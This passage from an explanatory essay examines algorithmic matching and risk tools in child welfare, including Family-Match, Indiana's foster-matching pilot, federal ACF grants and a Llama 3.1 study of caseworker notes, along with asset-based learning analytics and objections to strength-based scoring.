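| Boy, aged 13 | 80% | 30% |

If the girl is placed first, in the home that suits her best, the boy goes to Home Y, and the expected number of lasting placements is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Swapping them gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The swap is better in total, but it lowers the girl's chance of a lasting placement to improve the boy's, and someone has to decide whether that is fair.

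If Home Y closes, the same rule gives Home X to the girl, since 90% is more than 80%, and the boy has nowhere to go. When there are too few homes, the matching tool becomes a ranking that favours children who are easier to place.

Decision dependency affects matching too. Records show how a child did only in the homes that staff chose. If staff send the most troubled teenagers to the most experienced foster parents, more of those parents' placements will break down, and a model that doesn't adjust for this could treat experience as a risk factor.

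### Family-Match

Family-Match, the best-known American matching tool, is meant to help social workers find suitable adoptive parents for children in foster care. Thea Ramirez, a former social worker who runs the non-profit Adoption-Share, developed it with the computer scientist Gian Gonzaga, according to VOA Learning English's *Investigation Finds AI Tool Does Not Improve Adoptions*. Gonzaga and his wife, Heather Setrakian, who helped to build the model, had both worked at the dating company eHarmony. An eHarmony spokesperson said the company had no involvement and called the couple "simply former employees", according to the Taipei Times (2023).

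A 2023 Associated Press investigation, published in The Independent, reported that Virginia and Georgia dropped Family-Match after trial runs that produced only one or two adoptions a year. Both states later went back to working with Adoption-Share. Tennessee cancelled a pilot before introducing the tool, citing technical problems.

One or two adoptions a year is a poor result for a statewide tool, but it does not show that the matches were bad. Some of the children were among the hardest to place, and the trials had no comparison group to show how many would have been adopted without the software. A shortage of parents may have limited the tool more than its algorithm did, since even a perfect estimate of compatibility can't make a couple willing to adopt three teenage brothers.

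### Federal money for matching and for risk

Two years later, matching became federal policy. President Trump's order of November 13, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025), gave the health department 180 days to act on its plans for modernising child welfare. Besides recruitment and matching, the order calls for predictive tools to direct federal money to where it does the most good. It also requires an annual scorecard that rates states on measures including matching and placement disruptions. The order does not mention scoring families for risk.

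Much of what followed was still about risk. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) put matching last in its March 2026 list of uses that "include or could include" predictive tools. In a May progress report, ACF (2026) described its work on predictive analytics as a meeting and a paper on using risk models to keep children out of foster care, and did not mention matching tools. Later that month, ACF offered states $6 million for pilots and said the tools could divert low-risk families from the system and flag high-risk cases for immediate attention.

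Some of the ten pilots concern placements. The grants require every agency to train staff, consult the community and evaluate the results, according to StateScoop. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, said all the projects were for "decision support, not decision making". Nebraska's project has a strength-based name, Right Home, Right Time on TRACK, but its first aim in Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* is to "identify risk earlier".

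Two further funding offers in July 2026 were closer to the order's wording. In one, ACF (2026) planned to spend about $10.7 million on four regional centres that would use technology to improve matches for foster children awaiting adoption. Their duties would include developing and testing matching tools and protecting privacy. The other, ACF's *Foster Parents Network Analytics Hub (HUB)* (2026), offered up to $2.5 million for a data centre to help every state have more foster homes than foster children by 2029. If the hub succeeded, it would also make matching tools more useful, because they can do little when only one home is available.

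### Indiana's pilot

Indiana's pilot is closer to the order's aim. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (December 1, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Child Services has begun using its $600,000 federal grant to build a tool that matches foster children with families. The department plans to look for patterns in past placements that went well and try to repeat them. Staff and foster parents would see the suggested matches in a new interface, and staff could overrule the suggestions.

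In August, the department said in *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (Indiana DCS, 2026) that it would use the same grant to develop "predictive risk models" to help caseworkers assess families' needs. It did not mention matching. The plan may have become more specific since then, or the department may want to do both.

Harmony Gist, the department's chief of staff, said the current system relies on unstructured decisions based on intuition. The tool will probably use AI at some point, but the department's confidentiality rules limit that for now. Shannon Schumacher, who runs a foster care non-profit called The Villages, hopes the tool will speed up her staff's work, since they now search a large spreadsheet by hand.

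A faster search would help, but the state's larger problem is a shortage of homes. Nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living away from home in October 2026, slightly fewer than in January 2025, but the number of foster homes had fallen faster. In 2025, 228 children spent more than 23 hours in one of the department's offices, some sleeping on cots. A tool that ranks ten suitable families is of little use to these children if none of the families has room.

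Learning only from good placements would also be a mistake. If most successful foster parents in the records live in the suburbs, that may only be because staff have usually sent children there. The department would need to study failed placements too, and account for how staff chose the homes. It could then compare how long children stay in homes chosen with and without the tool.

### Following a family's goals through the notes

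Another approach is to track whether families are getting what they need to leave the system. The Canadian agency that worked with Moon and colleagues worried that it kept some families involved for too long. A set of 720 closed cases lasted an average of 275 days, and the longest lasted 840.

Each family normally has a service plan with long-term objectives and more specific activities, such as counselling. Caseworkers also write notes about every visit, call and email. The researchers wanted to find the notes that showed work on the plan, so that staff could see which cases were making progress.

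They used Llama 3.1, a small language model that runs on an ordinary computer, so the notes could stay under the agency's control. For each note, they had the model write a summary and then classify, yes or no, whether the summary showed work on a given activity. For comparison, the first author labelled about 6,000 notes from 100 families by hand, consulting two agency staff about the difficult ones.

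The table shows how well the model and the human agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 for no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Unrelated notes marked as progress | Progress notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
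| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model was worst at rejecting unrelated notes, especially in longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. Together, the figures for cases of 233 to 387 days imply that about a quarter of the notes it marked as progress were mislabeled. A supervisor who relied on the model could think that a stalled case was going well.

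Some of Llama 3.1's errors had simple causes. The researchers had removed names to protect privacy, so if a plan said the father should attend a class, the model might accept a note about anyone attending one. It treated almost any mention of safety as part of a "safety plan". It also missed a note about a mother in psychiatric care because it did not recognise the hospital's initials or the term "Form 1". The model is small and dated by current standards, and a newer one with a list of local terms would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

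Other errors would be harder to fix because people disagreed about the right answer. In one case, the plan called for separated parents to work with a family mediator. The parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them. The agency's managers might say this was not her job and so not part of the plan, but she was doing what the family needed.

In the longest cases, the plan often went out of date. A father might have a goal of spending more time with his son and then be placed under house arrest. The caseworker would then have to deal with lawyers and custody, and fewer notes would mention the original goal. A system that counted only planned activities would show a lack of progress just when the caseworker was busiest.

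Goals aren't always strengths. One activity in the agency's plans was for a parent to learn to control his anger, which restates a problem as a task. A record of progress can also easily be turned into a risk score. Moon, Tamura and Guha did this for a simulation in *The Accuracy Trap*, but any agency with the same labels could do it in practice.

### Asset-based learning analytics

In education, a strength-based approach is usually called asset-based. *Toward Asset-based Instruction and Assessment in Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Ocumpaugh, Roscoe and colleagues, 2024) argues that educational software is usually designed to find what students lack, and that designers should build on the strengths students bring. A student who has run a family shop since she was 15 may know a lot about accounting that her maths grades don't show.

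Strength-based alternatives are still mainly proposals. The nearest tests are of a related idea, dispositional learning analytics, which combines course data with surveys of students' motivation and ways of studying. *In Search for the Most Informative Data for Feedback Generation* (Tempelaar, Rienties and Giesbers, 2015) reports a test with 922 students in an introductory quantitative methods course. Scores on practice tests were the best predictors of performance, while basic data from the learning management system added little. The surveys were most useful early in the course, before there were many test results.

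This suggests asking students about themselves can fill a gap in the data, particularly for first-term students, for whom models have the least data. But the surveys covered both good and unhelpful habits, and better prediction does not mean that more students pass. The Dutch trial in which counsellors saw risk information but had no guidance on what to do is a reason for caution.

An asset-based version of that trial would be easy to run. Half of the counsellors would see only the usual warning about a student. The others would also see, with the student's permission, that she had passed her hardest course and belonged to a study group. That might give these counsellors a better way to start the conversation. The university could check whether their students were more likely to reply, pass their courses and stay enrolled.

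### Objections to counting strengths

Strengths can be even more subjective than risks. In the Washington study, caseworkers' forms often contradicted their own notes about something as concrete as an unsafe home, and caseworkers are unlikely to record "resilience" more consistently. Agencies could limit the problem by recording facts that others can check, such as whether an aunt has agreed to take the children at weekends, and by letting parents correct the list of strengths.

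Well-off families may also have more strengths to record. They can pay for childcare, music lessons and a private therapist, while a mother who grew up in foster care may have no relatives to put on a form. A blank field could mean that she has no support or that nobody asked, but a score like the invented county's would count it against the family either way. Staff in Wisconsin were supposed to talk to teachers and others who knew a child before completing CANS, but with high caseloads they usually spoke only to the foster parents.

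Agencies could avoid this by using a family's strengths to plan help and keeping them out of the score. The lack of a grandmother to help would then be a reason to offer the mother a weekend's respite, but it wouldn't affect whether an investigator visits. This is also closer to what the Kansas social workers intended.

A more serious worry is that a family's strengths could lower its score even when a child is in danger. The grandmother's presence in the example takes about 1.7 off the model's total, slightly more than the 1.5 that three earlier reports add. Even a loving grandmother can't protect a child if she doesn't know the child is being beaten. Fixed rules can prevent the worst mistakes. Structured Decision Making, for example, overrides the total after a severe injury to a very young child, but only if somebody has reported the injury.

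Strength-based tools also need more personal data about a family than most risk models do, because they may score a child's sense of purpose or search every note for progress. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that research with these records is entangled with oppression and surveillance. Running a language model on a local computer protects the notes from outsiders, but it doesn't limit what the agency can do with them.

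### The case for ending some uses

Some critics conclude from these objections that the problem is the agency's power over families, which a friendlier tool would not change. The law professor Dorothy Roberts argues in *Torn Apart* (2022) that the child welfare system polices Black families and should be replaced with direct support. On this view, a strength-based algorithm may do harm by making the system look more caring than it is. The workshop participants who suggested alternatives with little or no technology made a milder version of this argument. The Dutch commission similarly advised the government to stop data-driven fraud profiling.

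Without a score, staff would still have to screen hotline calls, and they would go back to using their own judgement or a manual checklist. There is evidence from both Allegheny County and Colorado that a score reduced unequal treatment, and the Colorado trial suggests that it also prevented some injuries. These results are a reason to keep testing scores that help staff decide whom to visit, but they don't address Roberts's larger argument about what the visits are for.

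The case for ending a particular use of a tool is much stronger when the tool has no demonstrated benefit and a mistake does serious harm. The Danish formula that gave toddlers lower risk scores is one example, and the Dutch fraud profile was another. Wisconsin could keep the CANS questionnaire, which many staff found useful at the start of a case, but stop using it to set foster parents' pay.
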